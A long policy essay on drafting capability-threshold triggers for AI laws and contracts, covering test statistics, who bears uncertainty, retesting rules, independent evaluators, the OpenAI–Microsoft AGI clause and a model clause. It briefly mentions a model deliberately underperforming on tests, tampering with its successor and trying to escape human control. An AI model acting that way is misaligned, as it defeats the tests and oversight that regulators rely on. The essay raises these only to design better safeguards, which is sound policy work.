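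When a pass mark is set at "human level", the credentials of the people tested are a poor guide to how high it will be. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, predicted the results of 50 such tests. They were right 48.5 per cent of the time, no better than chance. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), three groups decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Online workers who described themselves as experts in English scored 68.5 per cent, other online workers 69.0 per cent, and local students 80.8 per cent. A model that scored 75 per cent would pass if either group of online workers set the mark, but fail if the students did.

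Human scores also depend on the test conditions. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of questions about pictures. Just over half gave no human score, and another 28 per cent gave one without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit. The researchers then tested 153 people. Those who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards got 67 per cent right, while those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81 per cent. Thirteen of 20 models beat the first score, but only six beat the second. More time can also help people more than machines. *K-Bench* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which AI agents outscored human experts with a two-hour limit but scored below them with an eight-hour limit.

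An average adult is a sensible comparison for a law about what ordinary people can do, and a skilled worker is a sensible one for a contract about replacing staff. The best expert is a poor comparison for most safety laws, because a system can do great harm while performing well below that level.

The human score has random error too. If people get 70 of 100 answers right and a system gets 150 of 200, the system leads by 5 points, but the standard error of the difference is √(0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.75 × 0.25/200), or 5.5 points. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks evaluators to state this uncertainty and any differences between the human test and the AI one. A regulator would do better to measure people once, with a large sample, and write the score into the rule, so that nobody has to argue about it again in each case.

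### When fewer trials make a test easier

The "not significantly below 50 per cent" standard that Jones and Bergen used gets easier to meet as the number of games falls, and a short calculation shows by how much. If judges guess at random, the standard error of the win rate over n games is 0.5/√n. A one-sided test at the 5 per cent level rejects scores more than 1.645 standard errors below 50 per cent, so the lowest passing score is

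0.5 − 1.645 × 0.5/√n

| Trials | Lowest score "not significantly below 50%" | Lowest score that shows a true rate above 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32% | 63% |
| 100 | 42% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 47% | 48% |

The middle column shows that a system can pass by winning only 32 per cent of its games if the tester stops after 20. GPT-4.5 without a persona won 42 per cent of 76 games against online judges, which counted as not below chance. It would have failed with the same win rate over about 110 games.

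The rule becomes too strict when there are very many trials. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that with more than 11,000 trials, even a trivial difference from chance is statistically significant. A system that won 49 per cent of 11,000 games would fail, although a difference of one percentage point hardly matters.

A non-significant result is consistent with both real equivalence and too little data, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains, so it is a mistake to treat it as evidence that there is no difference. The remedy is to state in advance the largest difference that would not matter, called the margin, and require the whole plausible range of results to fall within it.

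Medicines regulators have used this method for decades to decide whether a new drug is acceptably close to an existing one. Under the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the new drug succeeds only if the confidence interval rules out its being worse by the margin or more. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. The margin was 8 percentage points. The observed difference was 0.1 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from −3.8 to +3.9, so the trial succeeded.

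The right-hand column of the table applies a margin of 5 points to the Turing test. The system now has to show that its true win rate is above 45 per cent, and the lowest passing score is

0.45 + 1.645 × √(0.45 × 0.55/n)

Anyone who wants a pass now has a reason to run more trials instead of fewer. A smaller margin requires more trials. A system that scores exactly 50 per cent needs about 270 to clear a 5-point margin and about 1,700 to clear a 2-point one.

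The drafter needs a substantive reason for the margin. One option from medicine is to look at how much experts differ among themselves, as *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025) does for software that detects seizures in newborns. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), still a draft, strongly discourages changing the margin after the trial, because it is hard to prove that the results did not influence the change. It also warns that a trial too insensitive to detect differences makes two treatments look more alike than they are. For the same reason, the rules of a Turing test should void any session in which ELIZA does not clearly fail.

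These formulas use the normal approximation, which is unreliable for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated many tests and found that, with 100 questions, the usual 95 per cent interval contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time. If a model gets all 20 questions right, the usual interval runs from 100 to 100 per cent. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which would start at 84 per cent for that model. The rule has to name the method because the choice can decide a close case. For example, six wins in 20 is significantly below 50 per cent by the normal approximation (p = 0.04) but not by an exact calculation (p = 0.06).

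A legal threshold also has to define what counts as a trial. If a model always gives the same answer to a question, asking 100 questions ten times each provides no more information about its general ability than asking each once. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions, and the second has a wider uncertainty interval. Games with the same judge are not independent either. Suppose 20 judges play 50 games each, and the results of any two games with the same judge have a correlation of 0.05. The 1,000 games then provide only as much information as about 290 independent games, or 1,000/(1 + 49 × 0.05).

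### Who bears the uncertainty

Inspectors of scales and fuel pumps face the same difficulty when a reading is close to the legal limit. OIML, the international body for legal metrology, offers two ways to deal with it in *The role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment decisions in legal metrology* (2017). Under "shared risk", the parties agree that neither will gain or lose from the uncertainty, and the inspector compares the reading directly with the limit. OIML sets a maximum uncertainty for this approach. The alternative is a "guard band", a gap between the legal limit and the reading at which the inspector acts.

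A guard band can favour either side. LabRulez's *Use of uncertainty in compliance* gives an example where the legal limit is 2 nanograms per gram and the regulator must be 95 per cent sure of a breach. The guard band of 1.6 raises the cut-off to 3.6, so a sample that measures 3.3 is compliant. If the laboratory assumes that errors are normally distributed rather than skewed, the cut-off falls to about 3.2 and the same sample fails.

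For an AI threshold, suppose the law exempts a system only if the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on its true rate is below 50 per cent. The developer then bears the uncertainty. With 150 trials, the system is exempt if it scores below

0.5 − 1.645 × √(0.25/150) = 43.3%

A system with a true rate of 40 per cent ought to be exempt. The standard error of its score is √(0.4 × 0.6/150), or 4 points, so the cut-off is 0.82 standard errors above its true rate. It scores below the cut-off about 80 per cent of the time, so about one such system in five comes under the law by chance.

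The number of trials needed rises steeply as a system's true rate approaches the line. For the same 80 per cent chance of being exempt, a system with a true rate of 30 per cent needs about 37 trials, and one at 45 per cent needs about 620. Running 620 trials would be feasible for short text conversations but not for the Remote Labor Index, which has only 240 projects. Even if the tester used all of them, the 45 per cent system would be exempt less than half the time.

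If the regulator bears the uncertainty instead, the law covers a system only when the lower bound is above 50 per cent. By symmetry, the regulator needs about 150 trials for an 80 per cent chance of identifying a system with a true rate of 60 per cent. Under this rule the developer benefits from a short test and may be slow to provide access for a longer one.

The burden should therefore fall on the developer in most safety laws. The developer knows the system best, can usually pay for more trials, and has a reason to run them if they might exempt it from the law. The argument is weaker for a small company that cannot afford hundreds of trials, and a regulator could pay for some of them.

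### When few systems are over the line

If few systems are over the threshold, a test that is usually right can still produce as many false triggers as true ones, or more. Suppose developers submit 30 models, of which 3 are over the threshold, and the test is right 90 per cent of the time for both groups. On average, it correctly flags 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 models and wrongly flags 27 × 0.1 = 2.7, so half of all triggers are false.

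With only one model over the line, 2.9 of the 3.8 expected triggers, or 76 per cent, would be false. A more accurate test would produce far fewer false triggers. If it were right 99 per cent of the time, only about 8 per cent of triggers would be false with three models over the line. A first filter, such as a compute threshold, also reduces false triggers, because fewer weak models are tested. If it removed 15 weak models and none of the three strong ones, a test that is right 90 per cent of the time would wrongly flag 1.2 models instead of 2.7, and 31 per cent of triggers would be false.

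The example is somewhat pessimistic, because a real test's error rate is rarely the same for every model. A model far below the pass mark will hardly ever score above it by chance. The number of errors therefore depends mostly on how many models are close to the pass mark, and in a competitive industry there may be quite a few.

### Putting a price on the two errors

Whether a high share of false triggers is acceptable depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that a system is over the line, given its test result and anything else the regulator knows. If the law covers the system, the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × C_false. If the law exempts it, the expected cost is p × C_missed. The law should cover the system when

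p × C_missed > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false/(C_false + C_missed)

If a false trigger costs $5 million in unnecessary compliance and a missed one costs $500 million in expected harm, the cut-off probability is 5/505, or about 1 per cent. The $500 million could represent a 1 per cent chance that a missed system causes $50 billion in damage.

Of the 30 models, the test clears 24.6 on average, including 0.3 that are over the line. A model that tests below the line therefore has a 0.3/24.6 = 1.2 per cent chance of being over it. This exceeds the 1 per cent cut-off, so the rule would cover every model regardless of its result. The test is not accurate enough to justify an exemption at these prices.

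| Rule for the 30 models | False triggers | Missed triggers | Expected cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover no model | 0 | 3 | $1,500 million |
| Follow one test | 2.7 | 0.3 | $163.5 million |
| Cover every model | 27 | 0 | $135 million |
| Exempt only after two low results | 5.1 | 0.03 | $41 million |

The last row assumes that the two tests make independent errors. If both use the same tasks and the same weak set-up, or if the model underperforms on purpose, the second test will tend to repeat the first one's mistake. The second test should therefore use different tasks and, if possible, a different team should run it.

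The choice of confidence level implies how costly a missed trigger is relative to a false one. If nothing was known about a system before the test, requiring a 95 per cent upper bound below the line exempts the system only when the chance that it is over the line is less than about 5 per cent. By the formula, this treats a missed trigger as 19 times as costly as a false one, since 1/(1 + 19) = 0.05. If a false trigger costs $5 million and a missed one $500 million, the ratio is 100, which calls for a bound of about 99 per cent. The system with a true rate of 40 per cent would then need about 250 trials instead of 150.

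Nobody can estimate the cost of a missed trigger precisely, but an order of magnitude is often enough. If a missed trigger cost $50 million instead of $500 million, the cut-off would rise to 9 per cent and a single low result would justify an exemption. In some contracts, a false finding costs more than a missed one. If a partner would lose rights worth $500 million when a system is wrongly found to have crossed the line, while a missed finding would cost $5 million, the parties should require 99 per cent certainty before the clause takes effect.

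### Retesting and grey zones

Developers will want to retest after an unfavourable result, and they release new versions often enough to have many chances. Suppose each test has a 10 per cent chance of missing a system that is above the legal threshold. The chance that five independent tests all catch it is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If a single low score is enough for an exemption, a developer who may test five times therefore has a 41 per cent chance of wrongly getting one, instead of the intended 10 per cent.

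Repeated testing can also hurt the developer. If a regulator may test a system below the threshold five times, and one high score is enough to bring it under the law, the chance of wrongly covering it rises from 10 per cent with a single test to 41 per cent.

One remedy is to make each test stricter. To keep the overall chance of a miss at 10 per cent across five attempts, each test may have only a 2.1 per cent chance of a miss (1 − 0.9^(1/5)). A simpler remedy is to add up all the trials of the same version and judge the total, so that a retest adds to the earlier results instead of replacing them. The rules have to fix the total number of trials beforehand, or the developer could stop when the running total is favourable.

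A rule with a grey zone requires a retest when the first score is close to the pass mark. The FDA notes that a promising result with a wide interval may encourage a second, possibly larger, study. An AI law could exempt a system that scores below 42 per cent in 100 trials and cover one that scores above 58 per cent. A system that scores in between would go through 400 new trials, and the law would cover it if its second score was above 50 per cent and exempt it if the score was below. The table compares this rule with a single pass mark of 50 per cent after 100 trials.

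| Distance of true rate from the line | Single line: wrong decisions | Grey zone: wrong decisions | Grey zone: average trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16% | 2% | 390 |
| 10 points | 2% | under 0.1% | 240 |
| 15 points | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 130 |

A single test of 500 trials would be slightly more accurate on the closest cases, with about 1 per cent wrong decisions, but every system would have to take all 500. With the grey zone, most of the extra trials go to systems near the pass mark. The grey zone also makes deliberate underperformance harder to hide, because a developer who wants a quick exemption has to aim for a score below 42 instead of 49, which is further from what the system's other results would predict.

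The boundaries in this example give equal weight to missed triggers and false triggers. If missed triggers do much more harm, the drafter should lower the score that earns an exemption and require a confidence bound in the second test as well. The second result has to be final for that version of the model, unless someone shows that the test was faulty.

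## Writing the trigger: who tests, when, and who settles disputes

A drafter with a good test and pass mark still has to specify who runs the test, when, and what happens if someone disputes the result. The fullest real example is a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, under which Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended for years on whether OpenAI had built AGI. The companies changed that condition more than once and dropped it in April 2026.

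### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify which humans, whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, or who decides. These omissions hardly mattered in a mission statement, but they became important in July 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Microsoft's commercial rights would end if OpenAI achieved AGI.

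OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened. Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, and the clause looked like a way for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights (Fortune, 2025). The vagueness therefore served OpenAI. Microsoft could have challenged a declaration in court, but the court would have had little to measure it against.

The companies' 2023 agreement reportedly added a profit threshold. According to a December 2024 report in The Information, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This favoured Microsoft, because its rights would last until OpenAI could, at least in principle, pay it in full. But the reported wording doesn't specify whether OpenAI had to earn the profits or only forecast them. If a system could earn $5 billion in profit a year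 for 20 years, OpenAI could have argued that it met the threshold on the first day, while Microsoft could have argued that it did so only in the twentieth year.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement did not specify who would choose the experts, what evidence they would see or how long they could take. A joint statement in February 2026 referred to a "contractual definition of AGI" but did not quote it.

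The panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration of AGI, but only OpenAI could start the process. This made some sense in the contract, because OpenAI had the most to gain from a finding of AGI. A safety law can't work this way, because a developer that would face new duties after declaring AGI has a strong incentive never to declare it.

The terms of April 2026 removed the problem. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Both Willison and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, conclude that the AGI clause is gone. The payments therefore did not depend on whether OpenAI's president was right when he said, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, that he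 believed the company had reached AGI.

A date and a cap are better than a capability test for dividing revenue, because both sides can plan around them. They are a poor substitute in a safety law, since nobody knows when a dangerous ability will appear. But a drafter can still copy the "whichever came first" wording from October 2025, which would have ended one of Microsoft's rights on a fixed date even if the panel had never met.

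### Who runs the test

The developer can test most cheaply and knows the system best, but it has a stake in the result. A state institute can have legal powers and handle secrets, but it needs scarce specialists and may come under political pressure. An independent body avoids some of these problems if it can get access to the system.

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. These assessors focus more on safety than on general capability, but a capability tester would need similar terms. Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Сизов (2026) quotes the terms in Ukrainian in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing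 an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show that OpenAI's arrangements are narrower.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, with their raw reasoning |
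| Publication | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If Apollo's team is contacted by an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish information from employees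 only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The limit on what Transluce can publish would be a serious defect in a legal test. If its staff found that an internal-only model had crossed a threshold, they could tell a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public. A statute should require the unredacted report to go to the regulator.

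Redactions can also prevent outsiders from checking a finding. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and explain what it had left out. These terms were better than those for an earlier review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Anthropic had the right to veto. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything in that review.

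Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. A statute can fix the lack of authority by giving the tester a right of access. Social ties are harder to fix in a small field. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors. There is also no settled system for funding independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), though it says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. A levy on all developers would keep the tester from depending on any one of them.

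The law must also separate running the test from deciding what the result means. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Competent readers of the same evidence can therefore agree about the danger and still disagree about which models have crossed a threshold. The developer should supply its own results, an independent tester should produce the official ones, and the regulator should decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

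### When to test

Until recently, outside testers often saw a model only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may use a model internally long before selling it, and the model could do harm during that time, for instance by tampering with its successor. The attack on Hugging Face supports this. OpenAI mainly blames an internal prototype for the attack, and a test required only before release would have missed that prototype.

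The main test should therefore come before internal use. The law has to define "internal use", since developers run a model constantly while they train it. One option is to say that internal use begins when the model first gets access to company systems outside the test environment, or when people outside the team that trains and tests it can first use it.

Testing during training gives an earlier warning, but an unfinished model may score well below the finished one. The drafter can allow for this by setting an early-warning line below the legal threshold. If the length of task that leading models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, in six months. With tests every six months and a legal threshold at 160-hour tasks, the early-warning line should be at about 160/3.2, or 50 hours. A developer whose model reached that line would have to test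 more often.

A second test before release would cover tools and training the developer has added since the first. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit finding state the conditions under which it is valid and lapse when those conditions no longer hold. Once a system is released, a law could require a new test after further training, a new tool that lets the system act on its own, or a serious incident, but not after every correction to the interface.

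### What the test covers and what follows

A safety law should cover the model with the strongest tools the developer sells or uses itself. Other companies may later add tools the developer has never seen, and it would be unfair to hold the developer to a score that depends on them. The law can instead require whoever adds a tool that substantially extends the system's abilities to notify the regulator and arrange a new test. In a contract about one product, the parties can name the configuration.

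Crossing the threshold can lead to a notice to the regulator, an audit, a licence requirement or a halt. The stronger the consequence, the more certain the regulator should be that the system has crossed it. In the earlier example, a missed trigger cost $500 million in expected harm and a false one cost $5 million. If the $5 million is the cost of an unnecessary audit, the law should require an audit when a system has more than about a 1 per cent chance of being over the threshold. If an unnecessary licence requirement costs $50 million by delaying release, the same formula gives a cut-off of 9 per cent, and if an unnecessary halt costs $1 billion, it gives 67 per cent. These figures assume that each measure would prevent the whole harm. An audit may miss the problem, which raises its cut-off, but it still needs far less evidence than a halt, so a single test result can justify an audit without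 justifying a halt.

Anthropic used a trigger of this cautious kind when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the company said it had not determined whether the model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had crossed the threshold for stricter safeguards. It activated the safeguards because, unlike with earlier models, it could not clearly rule this out. The safeguards made the model harder to steal and blocked a narrow range of dangerous requests.

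The same evidence can trigger a law that says "cannot rule out" but not one that says "has crossed". For example, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the early-warning threshold, which would meet only the "cannot rule out" wording. That wording works for requiring safeguards that still let the company sell its product. It would be harsh as the condition for a halt, because it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability.

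### Appeals and replacement tests

Under Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, a dispute about access or redactions goes to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the board committee. Every stage is inside the organisation being assessed. A legal test needs an outside panel that can see all the evidence, including the questions and any redacted material, and a right to appeal the panel's decisions to a court on points of law. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, but not to influence the conclusions.

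Developers are the obvious people to appeal a decision that a model is covered, but somebody also has to be able to challenge a wrongful exemption. Otherwise, appeals will correct only the errors that hurt developers. The tester is best placed to challenge exemptions because it has seen the evidence. Competitors have the motive but might use appeals to delay one another's products. Inexpensive duties, such as securing the model, should continue during an appeal. The panel also needs a deadline for ruling, because a model may be obsolete before an ordinary lawsuit ends.

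The clause must also specify how to replace a test that no longer separates systems by capability. The regulator can run the old and new tests on the same reference models before switching. Suppose twelve models take both tests. The seven that passed the old test score at least 48 on the new one, and the other five score at most 41. Any new pass mark from 42 to 48 would keep the same models covered. If the regulator also wants to make the rule stricter or more lenient, it should do so openly and not through the change of test.

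### Bright lines and official discretion

Some campaigners want to ban AGI and define it as any AI that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer Katalina Hernández objects in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (2025) that a rule defined by the catastrophe can't apply until it is too late to enforce. A law has to act on earlier conditions, and she suggests abilities such as replicating autonomously, acquiring resources at scale or deceiving people systematically. She argues that without precise lines, companies' lawyers will find the grey areas and treat fines as a business cost, much as multinationals use technically legal ways to avoid tax.

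Her argument is slightly overstated, because a ban on AI that *could* cause extinction could be enforced before extinction occurred. But the definition would still fail, because a court would have to rule on a forecast about which experts disagree widely, and a company could therefore contest every case.

Hernández's model is nuclear arms control, which uses figures such as 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. Nobody can measure deception as exactly as inspectors can weigh plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the figures to plan inspections, not to set the limits of a ban, and defines them as the approximate amounts for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. They are therefore closer to Anthropic's precautionary trigger than to a prohibition.

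One commenter on the essay warns that precise legal limits can miss the danger they are meant to prevent. The commenter argues that the US ban on assault weapons listed features that made a rifle look military, while some more powerful hunting rifles remained legal. The commenter would prefer a list of forbidden acts plus a ban on any new route to the same danger. Hernández answers that companies' lawyers will work from the written text, whatever its drafters meant.

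Japan's tax authority may show how discretion can work despite such lawyers. A reader of the essay's Substack version who works in Tokyo says its officials keep the lines ambiguous and penalise companies for violating the spirit of the law. They also publish answers to companies' questions and honour those answers unless someone exploits a loophole in bad faith. The reader admits that such a system could become corrupt or unstable, but trusts the officials' professionalism to prevent this.

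The US government used its discretion with much less explanation in 2026. In June an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system. In early November, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

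Officials with this power can act within days on a danger that no test covers, and a developer cannot train a model to stay just below a line that nobody has published. But other developers could not learn from the episode which abilities would get a model withdrawn, and outsiders could not tell whether the government was treating companies alike. The best arrangement is a published test for ordinary cases and a reserve power for unexpected ones. Each use of the reserve power should come with written reasons and an expiry date. If officials use it repeatedly for the same ability, they should add that ability to the test.

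### Pauses that begin with a test score

According to a reply to Hernández's essay, the campaign group PauseAI has proposed banning the training of any model that has more than 10^12 parameters, uses more than 10^25 FLOP, or is expected to score above 86 per cent on the MMLU exam. Using an expected score allows the rule to apply before training, but someone has to forecast the score.

The MMLU threshold shows how quickly such a trigger can become outdated. OpenAI reported a score of 86.4 per cent for GPT-4 in 2023, so the ban would now cover models far weaker than the leading ones. PauseAI defends its threshold by arguing that the right thresholds are hard to find and that setting them too high could be fatal, so it prefers to be cautious.

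Al Ramiah and colleagues, who include Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI, would instead trigger a pause with their compute limit, which an expert panel could revise regularly. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, so it may be premature to talk of verifying companies' safety claims. This is less of a problem for starting a pause, because capability tests at least produce scores that can trigger one. It is a bigger problem if the pause ends only when a system is shown to be safe, because nobody yet has a reliable test for that.

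Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training in 2026 after a series of incidents, not because a model had reached a particular score. A law should likewise let a serious incident trigger a review, whatever the system scored. Any halt that follows needs a condition for lifting it, such as fixing a named security flaw, and a date on which the regulator must justify continuing it.

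### A model clause

This clause is for a safety law, and the figures are examples. The italic text is the clause, and an explanation follows each part.

1. *The purpose of this clause is to ensure that developers secure and audit AI systems that can do skilled work across many fields.* A court or regulator can judge the test against this purpose, and the clause avoids the word "AGI".

2. *The regulator shall publish a test, a pass mark and rules for the set-up, and appoint a tester that is independent of all developers. A levy on developers shall pay for the test.* The questions stay secret until the round ends, but everyone knows the standard. The tester does not depend on any one company for its income.

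3. *A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold shall have it tested before internal use, before release, and after any change likely to raise its score substantially.* Compute only determines who takes the test.

4. *The tester shall have full access to the model and use the strongest tools that the developer sells or uses itself.* This covers what the system can do and prevents the developer from submitting a weakened version.

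5. *A system is covered unless the results show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its true score is below the pass mark.* The developer bears the uncertainty, as in Anthropic's precautionary trigger. If the first result is close to the mark, the rules for the test can provide for more trials.

6. *The developer of a covered system shall notify the regulator within three days, secure the model immediately and complete an audit before release. The regulator may halt work on the system only if the audit or an incident reveals a serious danger, and shall state what would end the halt.* The burden on the developer rises with the evidence. Liability for harm is a separate decision.

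7. *The regulator may cover any other system for up to 60 days if it publishes its reasons.* This deals with dangers that the test does not measure. The regulator may withhold details that would help someone misuse the system.

8. *The developer or the tester may appeal within 14 days to an independent panel, which shall see all the evidence and decide within 30 days. Duties to notify and secure continue during the appeal.* Either kind of error can reach the panel, and a developer cannot appeal merely to postpone basic security.

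9. *The regulator shall review the test every six months and compare any replacement with the old test on the same models. Existing decisions stand until a new test replaces them. If the regulator misses two reviews in a row, every model above the compute threshold is covered until it completes one.* An outdated test can't quietly end the duties, and developers have a reason to press for a new one.

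## Making liability depend on a capability threshold

A safety law imposes duties before anyone is hurt, while liability law determines who pays afterwards. A legislature could also use a capability threshold in liability law, by applying a stricter rule to systems that score above it.

US law offers the victim of an accident three main routes to compensation. In negligence, the victim must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. In product liability, the victim must prove that a product was defective, for instance because a safer design was feasible, and the manufacturer may then have to pay however careful it was. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities requires neither carelessness nor a defect. If a construction company blasts rock with dynamite and cracks a neighbour's wall, it must pay for the damage even if it took every precaution.

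Negligence law already adjusts to capability without a threshold. In a 1947 case, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Suppose a system has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm, and better monitoring would halve that chance. The monitoring would prevent $10 million of expected harm a year, so a developer would be negligent for refusing to spend $8 million a year on it, but not for refusing to spend $12 million. If a more capable system could cause $5 billion in harm with the same probabilities, the developer would have to spend up to $50 million.

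A capability threshold would mainly make liability more predictable. The developer, its customers and its insurers need to know before release which rule will apply, and they could learn this from a published test. By the time a case reaches court, the accident itself is usually better evidence of danger than any test score.

### Aguirre's three properties

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He considers a system easier to manage if it lacks any one of the three. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, a basic personal assistant may be general and autonomous but not very intelligent, and a highly capable system that only answers questions lacks autonomy.

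Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* turn this idea into five tiers of regulation. Several tiers require a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
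| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing a bounded risk, plus controls such as a permanent off-switch |
| RT-4 | Also above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Under the liability rule, building or operating a system that is strong in all three properties would count as abnormally dangerous, and everyone responsible for it would be strictly liable, jointly and severally. A victim could recover the full amount from any of them, and they would then divide the cost among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

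A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability through a "safe harbour" by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive, or guaranteed to be safe and controllable. An agency or accredited auditor would have to approve the safety case. Another safe harbour covers systems that use at most a tenth of the compute allowed by the caps, which is 10^26 FLOP for training, and requires only a credible estimate of compute. A distilled model's total includes the compute used to train the larger model it learned from, so distillation would not bring a model under the limit.

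Aguirre wants the difference in liability to change what companies build. He hopes they will avoid full AGI until they can make it trustworthy, and he proposes liability first because a new regulator would take longer to set up. He thinks that in the long run liability is "not the right mechanism for preventing large-scale risk" and that most of the prevention has to come from regulation.

### Measuring the three properties

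The *Appendixes* define each property in words and examples, without pass marks.

A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out tasks with many steps without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily adapt it to do so. METR's time horizon is the closest existing measure, and a law could set the line at, say, 40-hour tasks. But the time horizon also depends on skill, so an agent that fails a week-long task may have worked independently throughout and made a mistake. Autonomy also depends on the configuration, since the same model can be passive in a chat window and autonomous once it has tools and permission to use them. The safe harbour therefore requires a system to stay passive "even under modest modification", and a statute would have to define "modest", perhaps as two weeks' work by one engineer with public tools. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general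 and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous, in which case the leading models could rarely qualify as passive.

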